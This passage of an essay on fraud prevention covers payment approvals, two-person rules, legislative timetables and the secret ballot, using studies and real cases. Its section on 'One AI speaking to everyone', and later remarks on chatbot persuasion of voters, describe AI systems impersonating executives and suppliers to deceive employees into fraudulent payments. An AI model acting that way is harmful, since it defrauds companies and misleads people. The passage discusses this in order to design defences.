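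None of these figures measures how well separation of duties prevents fraud. Frauds that a colleague stops with a phone call seldom reach the news, so most published cases are ones in which a company's controls failed or did not exist.

### Too few people

Many small firms cannot fill three roles. Scam.SG notes that in small Singapore companies one employee may receive the invoice, confirm it and prepare the transfer. A firm with two people has to combine two of the steps, and the best choice depends on the owner's main concern. If it is a dishonest bookkeeper, the owner should release every payment. If it is an outside deceiver, it matters more that whoever received the request does not also make the confirming call, because a person who already believes the message will treat the call as a formality. An owner who makes the call and then releases the money guards fairly well against both,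 provided that the request went to the bookkeeper. If it went to the owner, the bookkeeper has to make the call.

Someone who works alone has nobody to divide the task with, but an outside accountant could confirm new payee accounts, or the bank could hold the first payment to each one.

### Borrowed passwords

Software assigns duties to user accounts, so an employee who knows a colleague's password can complete a payment alone, even though the record will show two names.

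Nash and Poland saw that staff break such rules for ordinary reasons. At lunchtime, the only person present who can authorise a payment may be a supervisor who has already entered the invoice. If the rules allow no way forward, people "borrow" passwords. Nash and Poland's remedy is for a colleague who is authorised to enter invoices to re-enter this one and take responsibility for it, much like crossing out a signature and having someone else sign. The supervisor can then authorise the payment. Sandhu would let the colleague take over the entry without redoing any of it.

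Sandhu's version is convenient but risky when someone is trying to manipulate staff. A supervisor fooled by someone posing as the chief executive can ask a clerk to sign the entry, and the clerk has no reason to check it. The record then shows that another person was involved, although nobody else has examined anything. A company could allow this for typing in an invoice, where it matters little who does the typing. When the task is confirming a bank account, the new signatory should have to make a new call.

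### Rank

Senior people can weaken a division of duties by holding permissions for every step or by giving orders to the people who hold them.

Permissions are the easier problem. Sandhu thinks supervisors should be able to do clerks' work when clerks are absent, but warns that this would be "extremely dangerous" unless the software stops them from approving what they entered. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, that users should have only the powers their jobs require, suggests going further with the most senior staff. A chief executive rarely needs to enter or release payments, so removing that power causes little inconvenience. An attacker who deceives the chief executive would then need someone else to make the payment.

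Orders are harder to deal with because the other person involved usually reports to the chief executive. Scam.SG argues that a genuine chief executive can tolerate a five-minute verification that protects a six-figure sum. That is true, but only the employee who insists on it takes a personal risk. The rule can reduce that risk by treating a senior person's instruction as a request that starts the three steps but never counts as one of them. Software that doesn't let anyone skip a step also helps, because the employee can truthfully tell an impatient superior that skipping one is impossible, although real emergencies need some separate provision.

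### One AI speaking to everyone

An AI system can keep its stories consistent more easily than a human gang when deceiving three employees. It can email the clerk as the supplier, phone the purchasing officer as the supplier's finance department and message the finance manager as the chief executive, while keeping a full record of what it has told each of them. If the officer mentions a doubt, the system can send the finance manager an explanation a minute later.

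Consistent lies don't help the attacker much if the employees rely on evidence that existed before the attack. The system can call the purchasing officer repeatedly, but under the rule, incoming calls don't count as evidence. It can't alter the telephone number in a signed contract or create a delivery that the warehouse never received. Records in an email account are weaker evidence, because an intruder can read them and may be able to add to them. The contact list used for confirming accounts should therefore be stored where a stolen email password doesn't give access to it.

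The system can also deceive the supplier's staff. Posing as the supplier's finance director, it could tell the receptionist that the company has moved its account and that customers may call to ask for the new account number. The receptionist would then read out the fraudster's number in good faith, much as the chief executive in Singapore passed on a false order. Asking for a named person in the supplier's finance department makes this harder, since that person is more likely to know where the company banks.

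Companies that hand payment work to software also have to decide how to divide it. In 1990, Sandhu considered some specialists' argument that a single program could prepare, approve and issue a payment, as long as its programmer did not run it. Sandhu wanted three separate programs instead, with no programmer able to change all of them. The same reasoning applies to AI agents that process invoices, because three copies of one model reading the same email would probably fall for the same message, even if each had a different role. At a minimum, the payment should be confirmed by a person, or by a system that does not read the email and gets the account number from the supplier by another route.

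## Add a second approver who can refuse

Dividing a payment into steps gives each employee one fact to check, but nobody has to judge the payment as a whole. Under a two-person rule, two qualified people judge the same action, and it cannot go ahead unless both agree.

The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) sets out a detailed two-person rule for nuclear weapons, the "Two-Person Concept", to prevent anyone acting alone from doing anything wrong or unauthorised to a weapon. At least two authorised people must be present during any task in a "no-lone zone". Both must be certified as reliable, trained, assigned to the task and familiar with its safety requirements. Each must also be able to recognise a wrong act promptly, and must immediately try to prevent or stop it.

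A second person in the room counts only if they are qualified, so a visitor without the qualifications needs an escort of two qualified people. The Air Force also counts it as a violation if a lone person had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, whether or not they did. A company that copied this standard would record a violation, even if no money was lost, whenever one employee could have sent a large payment alone, for example because a clerk knew the finance director's password.

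The Air Force's rules for tamper-revealing seals show how a two-person rule differs from separation of duties. People who store unused seals can't also install them, which is separation of duties because storing and installing are different jobs. But only a two-person team may install a seal, so both members are responsible for the same work. The guard who controls entry to a no-lone zone also can't serve as the second person for someone inside. The current instruction (US Air Force, 2020) keeps the two-person concept and separately requires split handling and split knowledge of critical components.

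A second signature given by habit is weaker than either arrangement. A finance director who approves forty payments on a phone between meetings can refuse any of them, but hasn't looked at anything that would reveal a fraud.

In missile silos, the rule is also built into the equipment. According to *Two-man rule*, an online reference article, the crew must turn two keys placed too far apart for one person to reach both in time, so someone who stole both keys would still need a partner. Two passwords don't give this protection, because staff can borrow them. Requiring each approver to use their own physical device comes closer.

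### The odds of fooling two people

Let p be the probability that a fraudulent request persuades one approver. In a share b of cases, the two approvers rely on the same thing, such as a forged document or a voice they both recognise, so whatever fools one fools the other. In the remaining cases they judge independently, and the attacker has to succeed twice. The probability that both approve is therefore

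bp + (1 − b)p².

Suppose each approver fails with probability p = 0.2, a figure chosen only for illustration. If the approvers fail independently, both fail in 4% of attempts. If a shared cause makes them fail or succeed together in half of attempts, and they are independent in the rest, both fail in 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.04, or 12%, of attempts. An attacker who succeeds with probability q on each try will succeed at least once in 20 independent tries with probability 1 − (1 − q)²⁰.

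| Approvers | One attempt succeeds | At least one of 20 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 99% |
| Two, b = 0.5 | 12% | 92% |
| Two, b = 0 | 4% | 56% |

A second approver therefore only lowers the odds that a fraud succeeds. At $5 per attempt, as in the earlier example, 20 attempts cost $100, which an attacker would pay for a 56% chance at $2 million.

The company can do much better by limiting attempts. If the attacker gets only one try, the chance of success stays at 12% even with b at 0.5. Three tries would raise it to 32%. But a refusal has to block more than the refused form, because the attacker can open another account and invent another story. After a suspicious refusal, the company could warn every approver and hold all other first payments to new accounts until someone has investigated. This would protect the company, although the attacker could still try nineteen other companies.

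The formula also shows why adding more approvers is often a poor remedy. With b at 0.5, a third approver lowers the chance that one attempt succeeds from 12% to 10.4%, and no number of approvers can bring it below 10%, because they all share the same weakness. Keeping two approvers and halving b lowers the chance to 8%.

### What the second approver sees

Hospitals have used double-checking for decades, but a second check can easily lose its independence. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports on 298 nurses who were observed giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a second nurse to check 3,563 of those doses. Nurses complied almost every time, but only 36 of the checks, or 1%, were independent. In 92.5% of cases the check was "primed", meaning that one nurse gave the other information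 that might influence the result, for example by holding up a syringe and saying what was in it.

These compulsory checks had no clear benefit. The odds of an error were 11% lower when a double check was completed than when it was missing or incomplete, but the uncertainty range was from 35% lower to 21% higher. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours of work per 1,000 doses. Where double-checking was optional, nurses chose it for about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those. The nurses may have checked more carefully because they saw a reason to, or the doses they chose may have differed in other ways. Only 36 of the compulsory checks were independent, so the study provides little evidence on whether independent checking works.

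Other research is inconclusive. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good. Two of those three tested whether double checks were linked to fewer errors, and only one found a clear link. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* replied that hospitals should keep using independent checks judiciously. That is reasonable, since a lack of good studies doesn't show that the checks fail.

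A simulation gives a better idea of what a second person can catch. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, planted two errors in a mock treatment and assigned 43 pairs of nurses to a drug that required either a single or a double check. The wrong dose got past 91% of the single-check pairs and 67% of the double-check pairs. Every double-check pair noticed the wrong drug, compared with 54% of the single-check pairs. Independent checks caught both errors more often than primed ones. But the two groups handled different drugs, so some nurses may have been more careful because of the drug itself.

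A record that two people checked something is also weak evidence of what they did. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation that included doctors, nurses and healthcare assistants, participants typically performed only one of the seven parts of a double check. Fewer than half checked the dose, the part performed most often.

In a payment system, the clerk primes the director by writing "urgent transfer for the acquisition, as discussed with the chief executive", and the director then finds that the form matches the story. Software can instead show the director the amount, the receiving account and the date someone added that account, and require the director to state, without the clerk's help, what the payment is for and which company record supports it. If no contract or board decision mentions an acquisition, the director has a reason to refuse before hearing any claim that the deal is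 confidential.

The director should not see or hear the persuader either. A director who joins the video call might spot a flaw in the imitation, but would be judging the same performance that fooled the clerk, which raises b. Keeping the director off the call loses that chance of detection but protects a more reliable one. A director who needs more information can check through a separate channel.

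This separation can hide clues from the director, such as a misspelled address in the original email that the form leaves out. A company can have a security specialist examine the email and report only facts about its origin, so that the director gets the clues without reading the email's argument.

### Whether the approvers may confer

The clerk now sincerely believes the fraudster's story and wants the payment to go through, and could persuade a director who never meets the fraudster. An experiment on bribery suggests that the approvers should record their decisions before they talk.

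Anti-corruption bodies often recommend the "four-eyes principle", which requires at least two people to conduct a piece of business. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested it with 192 participants in Munich. In each round of a game, a player acting as a firm could send a bribe of up to 12 units, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted the bribe could then do the firm a favour, which gave the firm 16 units, cost the official 4 and took 24 from other participants or from a donation to Doctors without Borders. The same players stayed together for ten rounds.

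In some groups one official decided alone. In others two officials decided together, as follows:

1. Each official chose privately.
2. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again.
3. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for one minute.
4. If that failed too, the honest choice won.

Either official could therefore veto a corrupt deal. Yet corrupt deals succeeded in 25% of cases when one official decided alone, 42% when two officials split the bribe, and 47% when each received a full bribe. When the two officials disagreed at first, they ended up making the corrupt deal 73% of the time if each stood to receive a full bribe and 53% of the time if they split it.

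The messages help explain why so many vetoes disappeared. Only 12% of the 132 statements mentioned the harm to others, while more than half argued for a strategy that would bring in more money. In over three-quarters of the conversations where an official raised the harm, an argument for profit followed.

At the start, both officials privately favoured the corrupt deal in only about 24% of cases with full bribes and 22% with split ones. If either official's initial "no" had been final, two officials would have been about as corrupt as one. This would have removed the damage done by conferring, but the second official would still have added little protection, probably because both responded to the same bribe and had learned from each other in earlier rounds.

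Their private choices can provide a rough estimate of b. With full bribes, about 40% of individual first choices favoured the corrupt deal, so if the officials had chosen independently, both members of a pair would have favoured it in about 16% of cases. Both did in 24%, which corresponds to a b of about one-third. With split bribes, the same calculation gives about one-fifth. A company could estimate its own b by sending test requests to pairs of approvers and comparing their separate answers.

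The experiment is a better guide to bribery than to deception, because both officials earned money by agreeing and a deceived finance director does not. Its results also come from only 28 pairs of officials. Other evidence suggests that two people don't always behave worse than one. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) put the pair on the side of the firm paying the bribe and found no effect in a single round, but smaller or fewer bribes when the game was repeated.

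Monitors may also behave differently from people who make a decision together. *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws* (Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,506 people in nine nations, in which bribery fell substantially when a separate monitor might detect and report it. An approver should probably be more like this monitor than like the clerk's partner, with no bonus or deadline tied to completing the deal.

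For payments, the software can send the request to both approvers at the same time and hide each answer until it has both. A "no" should then stand, however good the clerk's explanation sounds. Discussion afterwards is still useful if it can change a "yes" to a "no" but not the reverse, since an approver who noticed a false address may persuade a colleague to withdraw approval. If an approver refuses an honest payment by mistake, it can return as a new request, supported by evidence that did not come from the person asking for the money.

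### When each relies on the other

The calculation so far assumes that p stays the same when a company adds an approver. In practice, a clerk may check less carefully because the director will look too, and the director may assume that the clerk has already checked.

After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged the US government to post more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that more guards could increase the very risks they were meant to reduce. The designer Don Norman summarises Sagan's three reasons in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004):

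- Supposedly independent safeguards can fail together. An accident on a DC-10 airliner destroyed the part of the fuselage that contained all its backup hydraulic lines.
- People shirk when others share the job. More than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down.
- People take more risks when they feel protected.

How much extra guards help depends on how much the guards shirk, which nobody has measured well. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), a reply to Sagan, starts with one guard who is 75% effective. In Sagan's model, each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 84% with two guards, 83% with three and 56% with five, and it falls to zero with six. If each added guard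 instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the figures are 87% for two, 90% for three and 92% for five. Bunn finds the multiplying version more plausible because many sites around the world use large guard forces, but says no public data show which version is right.

Both versions favour adding a second guard, but stronger shirking could reverse that. In the earlier example, the company's lone approver is fooled 20% of the time. If b is 0.5 and sharing the job makes each approver easier to fool, so that p rises from 20% to 31%, the pair is no better than the lone approver. If p rises to 35%, both approve a fraudulent request in about 24% of cases, which is worse than having one approver.

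One way to limit shirking is to make each approver responsible for a specific statement, such as "I found the board's decision on this acquisition and read it," rather than "Approved," which can mean almost anything. The specific statement is either true or false, and an auditor can ask to see the decision. Both approvers should sign the same statement separately, because giving them different facts to confirm would turn the rule into separation of duties.

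### Choosing the approver

The person asking for approval shouldn't choose who gives it. Angelovski, Marazzi and Szekely describe a bank cashier who wants to steal from an employer that requires two approvals, and so must find a willing colleague. A well-meaning clerk who has been deceived can cause the same problem by going to the most obliging manager.

Suppose a clerk and five managers would each approve a false request 20% of the time, independently of one another. If the clerk and one assigned manager must both approve, the chance that a false request gets through is 4%. If the clerk can ask the managers one after another until one agrees, that chance rises to about 13%, because the chance that at least one of the five approves is 67%. The software should therefore pick the manager. It can pick a substitute if that manager is away, but not if the manager has refused.

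Approvers need to be qualified as well as randomly chosen. The Air Force doesn't let two people with only interim certification form a team, though either may work with a fully certified colleague. A company could similarly prevent two new employees from approving a payment together. An approver chosen at random still has to know what a genuine acquisition looks like to recognise a false one.

Some people should not be approvers because of what they know. The US Department of Defense bars anyone with "Sigma 14" access from two-person teams that could reach a nuclear weapon. Sigma 14 covers sensitive information about how someone might defeat a weapon's controls. In a company, the equivalent is the administrator who can change payment limits or reset the approvers' passwords. If that administrator is also an approver, deceiving them once can defeat both the rule and the person meant to enforce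 it.

Popularity and long service are weaker grounds for choosing a second approver than they seem. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* warns managers against a "halo effect", in which they assume that employees they like are trustworthy. In one database it cites, guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. The same affection can make a colleague accept an employee's word without checking, even when the employee is not a thief but has been deceived. Trust between the approvers also matters when a customer picks the second one, as in India's proposal for a trusted person to approve some bank transfers.

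### Protecting a refusal

An approver who has the authority to refuse may still be too uncomfortable to use it. In the medication simulation by Douglass and colleagues, some junior nurses did not correct errors made by senior ones. The second approver for a payment should therefore not report to the clerk's manager or to the executive named in the request.

Checking can also damage a relationship between equals. In experiments by Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022), participants could report their own performance honestly or cheat for money, and a leader could check the report. Participants thought leaders who checked less often were more moral, trustworthy and competent, and trusted them with more money in a later game. This goodwill arose when the cheating was collaborative, but not when it was at the leader's expense. Honest colleagues may therefore resent checks less, though a director who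 rarely checks may still be the easiest to like.

If the rule requires the same check for every covered payment, the director doesn't have to show distrust of anyone in particular. The software can also hide who refused and show the requester only that the company has not approved the payment. This spares the director an angry call from the supposed chief executive and keeps the attacker from learning whom to target next. Approvers should be able to refuse a request without proving that it is fraudulent, because they often become uneasy before they have proof.

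Approvers also need time. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of why nurses skip these checks, lists interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk is low. A finance director who has to approve every invoice has the same problems. At 6.4 minutes per payment, the hospital average, 200 payments a day would take more than 21 hours. Restricting the rule to large first payments might leave three or four a day, which a director could examine properly.

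Even then, an approver may go years without seeing a fraud and get used to saying yes. Guards at American nuclear sites practise against mock attackers, but Bunn notes that they know when the test is happening, so it may not reveal shirking. A company can instead put an occasional fake request among the real ones, unannounced, and block the payment if both people approve it. The company should thank approvers who refuse a test, and those who refuse a genuine payment for a sensible reason. If it praises only people who turn out to be right, approvers will learn to refuse only when they are certain, and a good deception leaves few people certain that anything is wrong.

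## Slow down decisions made by groups: legislatures, courts and elections

A new law usually needs the agreement of a whole parliament, whereas a second approver gives a fraudster only one more person to persuade. Most parliaments also spread their decision over weeks or months. This delay can do more than a hold on a payment, because it gives people who would lose by a proposal time to learn about it, organise against it and look for its mistakes. A clerk holding a payment may wait alone, with only the caller's story to go on. Gersen and Posner (2007), in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*, argue that timing rules should both keep politicians from putting their own interests before the public's and counter failures of group deliberation.

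### Readings, second chambers and public comments

New Zealand's parliament has only one chamber, so much of the checking happens between the stages of a bill. McLeay, Geiringer and Higbee (2012), in *‘Urgent’ Legislation in the New Zealand House of Representatives*, describe a process that normally runs as follows:

1. Members debate the bill in general terms at its first reading.
2. A select committee, a small group of members, usually has six months to examine it. The committee accepts written submissions from anyone, holds public hearings and recommends changes.
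3. The House debates the bill again at its second reading, then goes through the details.
4. Members take the final vote at the third reading.

In December 2025 the New Zealand government accidentally voted for an opposition amendment that would create more new judges than it wanted. The gap between the bill's stages gave it time to correct the error, and RNZ (2025) reported that it was sending the bill back a stage to reverse the vote. The same gap would help if someone had tricked the government into voting that way.

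Someone who wants a bad law passed on this timetable has to keep the support of a majority of about 120 members for more than six months, while critics speak in public. In practice they have to persuade fewer people, because members nearly always vote with their party, so convincing the cabinet may be enough.

An open committee is also easy to overload. New Zealanders sent more than 600,000 submissions to the parliament elected in 2023, compared with 95,000 two parliaments earlier. RNZ reports that 295,670 of the more recent submissions concerned a single bill about the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between the British Crown and Māori chiefs. That bill was fiercely controversial, so the number probably reflects real public feeling, but software could now write that many submissions cheaply. Geoffrey Palmer, a former prime minister quoted in The Spinoff's *Concern as number of laws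 rushed through parliament surges*, described committees that try to hear most people but give them only about five minutes each. Too many submissions could use up the time a committee needs to find a mistake in a bill.

American agencies run a similar risk when they write regulations. An agency publishes a draft, commonly takes comments for 30 to 60 days, and has to answer the important objections before it issues the final rule. The Regulatory Review's *How Long is Too Long for Legislative Delegation?* (2020) describes an influential article in which McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued that the delay in this process exists partly because legislators wanted it. Because comments are not votes, ten thousand copies of a letter should carry no more weight than one. An agency that groups similar comments and answers each argument once can handle a flood of comments better than a committee that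 tries to hear everyone.

A second chamber puts a bill before another set of people. Britain's House of Lords can hold up most bills for about a year, after which the elected House of Commons can pass them without its consent. Members of the Lords do not face election, so public alarm puts less pressure on them than on members of the Commons.

### Sweden's two votes

Sweden's rule for amending its constitution comes closest to a guarantee. The Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, must adopt the same text twice, with an election between the votes. The Riksdag's *Constitutional amendments pending decision* explains that this leaves time to reflect and think through the consequences. A persuader who wins over one parliament must wait until voters have had a chance to replace it. The wait can last nearly four years, or only months if the first vote comes late in the term.

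| Procedure | Who has to stay persuaded | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand bill on the normal timetable | A majority of about 120 members, or the party leaders who direct them | More than six months |
| British bill that the Lords oppose | A majority of the 650 members of the Commons | About a year |
| American regulation | The agency's officials, after reading the objections | The comment period and the time it takes to write replies |
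| Swedish constitutional amendment | Majorities in two successive parliaments of 349 members, the second chosen by voters who have had time to object | Until after the next election |

Both Swedish votes need only a simple majority, so a government that narrowly wins two elections can rewrite the constitution. One-third of the members can force a referendum on a pending amendment, but ConstitutionNet's *Defending Democracy* notes that nobody had ever used this power.

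In October 2025 the Riksdag gave its first approval to a stricter rule. *Enhanced protection of democracy and the independence of the courts* sets out the new thresholds, which are at least half of all members (175) at the first vote and two-thirds (233) at the second. The Sweden Democrats requested a referendum on the change, which needed 117 votes, but the Riksdag rejected the request by 257 votes to 70. The stricter rule can take effect only if the Riksdag elected in September 2026 approves the same text.

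### When a majority suspends its own rules

A Swedish government cannot skip the election, because the constitution requires it. Most parliamentary timetables are much weaker. In New Zealand, a minister can ask the House for "urgency", which removes the waits between stages and needs only a simple majority. If the motion covers both the first and second readings, the bill never goes to a select committee. The majority that wants the bill can therefore waive the delay.

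In May 2025 the New Zealand government announced on a Tuesday morning that it would make pay equity claims harder to bring. It introduced the bill a few hours later, and the House passed it by Wednesday evening without public submissions, according to 1News' *Urgency under scrutiny as pay equity changes rushed through* (2025).

McLeay and colleagues counted 88 occasions between 1987 and 2010 when a bill bypassed the committee stage. The practice has since become more common. The Spinoff reports that 17.4% of bills in the first 940 days of the parliament elected in 2023 went through all their stages at once, the highest share in records going back to 2008. The share was 15.5% in the previous, Labour-led parliament. Louise Upston, the minister in charge of government business in the House, replied that all but ten of the bills that skipped a committee were either related to the Budget or passed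 in the government's first 100 days, and that there were good reasons for haste with all ten. Ministers must give a reason when they ask for urgency, but other members cannot debate it.

Governments also use urgency simply to get more sitting hours. After 2011, when the House began to allow extra sittings arranged in advance, the share of bills rushed through all stages fell from 10% to 3.1%. The new rule may not explain the whole drop, but the change suggests that people use an exception less often when they have an ordinary way to get what they need.

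A second chamber gives little protection if it considers a bill on the same day as the first. On Saturday 12 April 2025, Britain's parliament passed a law that let ministers take control of steel furnaces in Scunthorpe, which their Chinese owners were expected to close. Ghazi reports in *Anything but Ironclad* that the government published the bill less than two hours before the debate. The Commons then spent under three hours on it and the Lords under four. Members of the Lords proposed an expiry date and regular reports to parliament, but dropped these amendments when a minister promised to keep parliament informed. The official record at Parallel Parliament (2025) shows that the Lords passed the bill "without amendment". The case for speed was strong, because the furnaces might have closed during a normal timetable, but an expiry date need not have delayed the law.

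The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast-track Legislation* (2009) listed more than 30 British bills that had passed unusually quickly over 20 years. One witness said they made up under 5% of the total. The committee wanted governments to use the procedure only in exceptional circumstances. Governments had justified it by citing terrorism, economic crises and the need "to respond to public concerns", among other reasons. That last reason is the easiest to exploit, because a persuader who can alarm the public can give the government grounds to skip the delay.

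Another Swedish amendment, which the Riksdag approved for the first time before the 2026 election, treats crises more cautiously. The Riksdag's *Strengthened constitutional preparedness (KU8)* describes special powers that parliament could give the government only by a qualified majority, so a government with a narrow majority could not grant them to itself. Parliament could revoke the powers at any time.

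### Whether extra time makes better laws

Few researchers have tested whether laws passed more slowly are better. David Miers, a law professor, told the House of Lords Constitution Committee that it was "quite remarkable how little academic work there is" on emergency bills. McLeay and colleagues heard about a range of rushed bills that people involved considered faulty, but said they would need much more research to tell whether urgency usually harms the quality of laws.

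The best numbers come from *Can impact assessments tame legislative drift?* (Brenner and Fazekas, 2021), which tracked when parliaments amended more than 2,500 laws passed in France, Hungary, Italy and the United Kingdom between 2006 and 2012. A law that had spent twice as long in parliament was estimated to be about 7% more likely to receive its first amendment in any given month, although the estimate was uncertain enough that the true difference could be zero. If extra time removed mistakes, laws that took longer to pass should have needed fewer corrections.

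Delay may still be useful. Controversial bills take longer to pass, and their opponents may keep trying to change them afterwards, which could hide a benefit of delay. Amendments are also a rough measure of quality, since a new government may amend a well-written law because it disagrees with the policy.

Brenner and Fazekas found a much clearer difference for impact assessments, which are studies of a law's likely effects done before parliament passes it. Laws with an assessment were 32% to 42% less likely to receive a first amendment in a given month. Governments may choose to assess the laws they expect to last, so the assessments may not explain the whole difference. Still, the comparison suggests that anyone designing a delay should specify what people must do during it as well as how long it lasts. Brenner and Fazekas did not try to identify laws obtained by manipulation, so their study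 cannot show how well delay prevents them.

### Judges and juries

In American and English courts, one side generally may not discuss the merits of a case privately with the judge, and a lawyer who writes to the judge has to send the other side a copy. This can protect better against a persuasive lie than a long wait, because every argument reaches an opponent who knows the case and wants to expose errors in the argument. A company could do the same by copying the real chief executive into every message that the supposed chief executive sends to the clerk.

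The American Bar Association's model code for judges also bars them from investigating the facts of a case themselves, online or anywhere else. The same reasoning applies to chatbots, because if a judge privately asks one about a disputed event, neither side can see the answer or correct it.

Jurors receive similar instructions not to discuss or research the case. Courts can also isolate jurors in a hotel, where officials control their visitors, calls and news, but rarely do so because isolation is hard on them. American criminal juries usually have 12 members, who must agree unanimously. Someone who wants a conviction has to persuade every juror, but someone who wants to prevent a conviction has to persuade only one, and a hidden phone may be enough to reach that juror.

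### The secret ballot

Rules about private contact depend on judges and jurors obeying them. The secret ballot is stronger, because it protects even voters who are willing to sell their votes or too frightened to refuse. Suppose a landlord wants a worker to vote for a particular party:

1. The landlord offers money or threatens to dismiss the worker.
2. The worker votes.
3. The landlord finds out how the worker voted.
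4. The landlord pays the worker or carries out the threat.

Secrecy removes the third step. The worker can agree to everything, vote for another party and lie about it afterwards. The landlord knows this and has little reason to pay. A bigger bribe or threat does not help, because it still gets only a promise that nobody can check. Bought and coerced votes are a class of errors, as the term is used in software, because both happen when somebody can verify a vote.

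Secrecy has to be compulsory to have this effect. If voters could choose to show their ballots, the landlord could demand to see them and treat a refusal as disobedience. Compulsory secrecy protects voters by preventing them from proving how they voted, even if they want to.

Small practical details can defeat the secret ballot. *Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2006) describes how German parties once printed their own ballot papers, so a poor man could often get only the paper for the local squire's choice. In France, officials could recognise votes by the thickness, colour or size of the paper until a reform in 1913. The remedy, which Australia introduced in 1856, is a single government-printed paper that lists every choice.

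Chile adopted such a ballot in May 1958. Before then, a voter had to ask for a particular party's ballot, and large landowners controlled the votes of their *inquilinos*, permanent workers who lived on their estates. These workers were better off than migrant labourers, so they had much to lose if a landowner threw them out. Only literate people could register, so landowners taught them to sign their names, and went with them to the polls.

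The published version of the study, Baland and Robinson (2008), examines whether the reform ended this control. If it did, right-wing parties, which the landowners supported, should have had an advantage in places with many inquilinos before 1958 and lost it afterwards. The 2006 working paper tests this prediction by comparing the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965 in 246 of Chile's 295 municipalities.

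The right-wing share of the vote fell by 16.2 percentage points in municipalities with relatively few inquilinos and by 30.3 points in those with many. The difference of 14.1 points is a rough estimate of the effect of losing control over these workers' votes. A more detailed analysis, which allowed for lasting differences between municipalities, found that in 1957 the right's share of the vote was about 6.1 points higher where the ratio of inquilinos to voters was 14 percentage points higher. By 1965 this relationship had disappeared.

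Other changes during those eight years may have contributed. The Christian Democrats, a party founded in 1957, were winning over rural voters, and many more people had registered to vote. The results also became weaker when Baland and Robinson allowed each province to change in its own way. The effect was smaller in 1961 than in 1965, perhaps because workers needed time to believe their votes were secret.

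Land prices offer some further support. A later article, whose summary Bellemare quotes in *Land and Politics*, found that the reform reduced land prices by about 26% where this system of employment predominated. Buyers had apparently been paying for political control as well as the land itself, although fear of land reform could also have lowered prices.

### Postal votes and photographs

Postal voting weakens ballot secrecy because people mark their ballots outside the polling booth. A relative or an employer can watch, or fill in the ballot and ask for a signature. The voter can also show the completed ballot to a vote buyer before posting it. Abolishing postal voting would take the vote away from some people who are ill or far from home. A narrower remedy is to let people replace an earlier vote. Estonia does this for online voting, where only the last online vote counts and a paper vote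 cancels any online one. Someone who coerces a voter then has to keep watching until voting closes to make sure the vote isn't replaced.

A photograph taken inside the booth creates a similar problem. A vote buyer may accept it as proof, even though the voter may be able to photograph one ballot, spoil it and ask for another. AI may make such photographs less useful to buyers, since anyone can now convincingly fake one showing a ballot marked for any candidate. But a continuous video from marking the ballot to putting it in the box would be harder to fake, so polling stations still have a reason to keep cameras out of the booth.

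Secrecy also protects only the choice on the ballot. An employer may still be able to see who votes, joins a union or attends a demonstration. Members of parliament usually vote in public so that voters can hold them to account, but this also lets anyone who has bribed them check how they voted.

### Persuasion that outlasts the timetable

The secret ballot does not protect voters from deception, because a voter whose mind a chatbot has changed will sincerely choose the candidate it recommended, even in private. A long timetable gives some protection against a brief campaign, since most of the effect of one conversation fades within months. But software can repeat the conversation for years at little cost, while volunteers on the other side get tired or run out of money. Even Sweden's two votes offer little protection if such a campaign keeps enough voters persuaded until the election.

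Delay also favours the status quo. Under Sweden's proposed rule, 117 members could block an amendment that the other 232 wanted, even if it corrected a serious fault. A persuader who likes the current law would only need to raise enough doubt to stop a sufficient majority from forming in time. If manipulation had produced that law, the delay would protect it too. An expiry date reverses this advantage for a law passed in haste, because its supporters have to win a second vote to keep it, after its opponents have had time to examine its effects.

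## Allow for emergencies without giving attackers a way round

Money sent in haste usually can't be recovered, unlike a bad law passed in haste, which a parliament can repeal. But some payments can't wait, so anyone who designs a hold on payments also has to decide what happens in an emergency.

Suppose a bank holds large payments to new accounts for 24 hours. At nine in the evening, a retired teacher who banks there gets a call that seems to be from a daughter travelling abroad. The caller says she has been in a road accident and the hospital won't operate tonight without $8,000. Someone introduced as a nurse then reads out an account number. The teacher can't tell from the call whether the daughter is hurt or software is imitating her voice.

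If the bank's app has a "This is an emergency" button that releases the payment at once, a teacher who believes the call will press it, just as a customer who gives in to a seller will usually sign a waiver too. Suppose the hold would stop 60% of frauds if nobody could skip it, but 95% of deceived customers press the button. The hold then applies to only the remaining 5%, so it stops 3% of frauds. The bank can still advertise a 24-hour hold, but it guarantees only that it won't release the money early unless the customer asks.

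### No override, or somebody else's

Some web security rules have no override. Browsers warn people when they cannot confirm that a connection is secure, and many people click past the warning. *Strict Transport Security*, a draft web standard, calls this "click-through insecurity" and lets a website tell browsers to block the page instead, with no button to continue. Hodges et al. (2012), in *HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS)*, kept this approach in the final standard, under the heading "No User Recourse".

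A visitor who can't open a web page usually loses little, and the site's owner can fix the fault. The teacher may have much more to lose. A rule with no override would block a real hospital's request tonight as well as a fraudster's.

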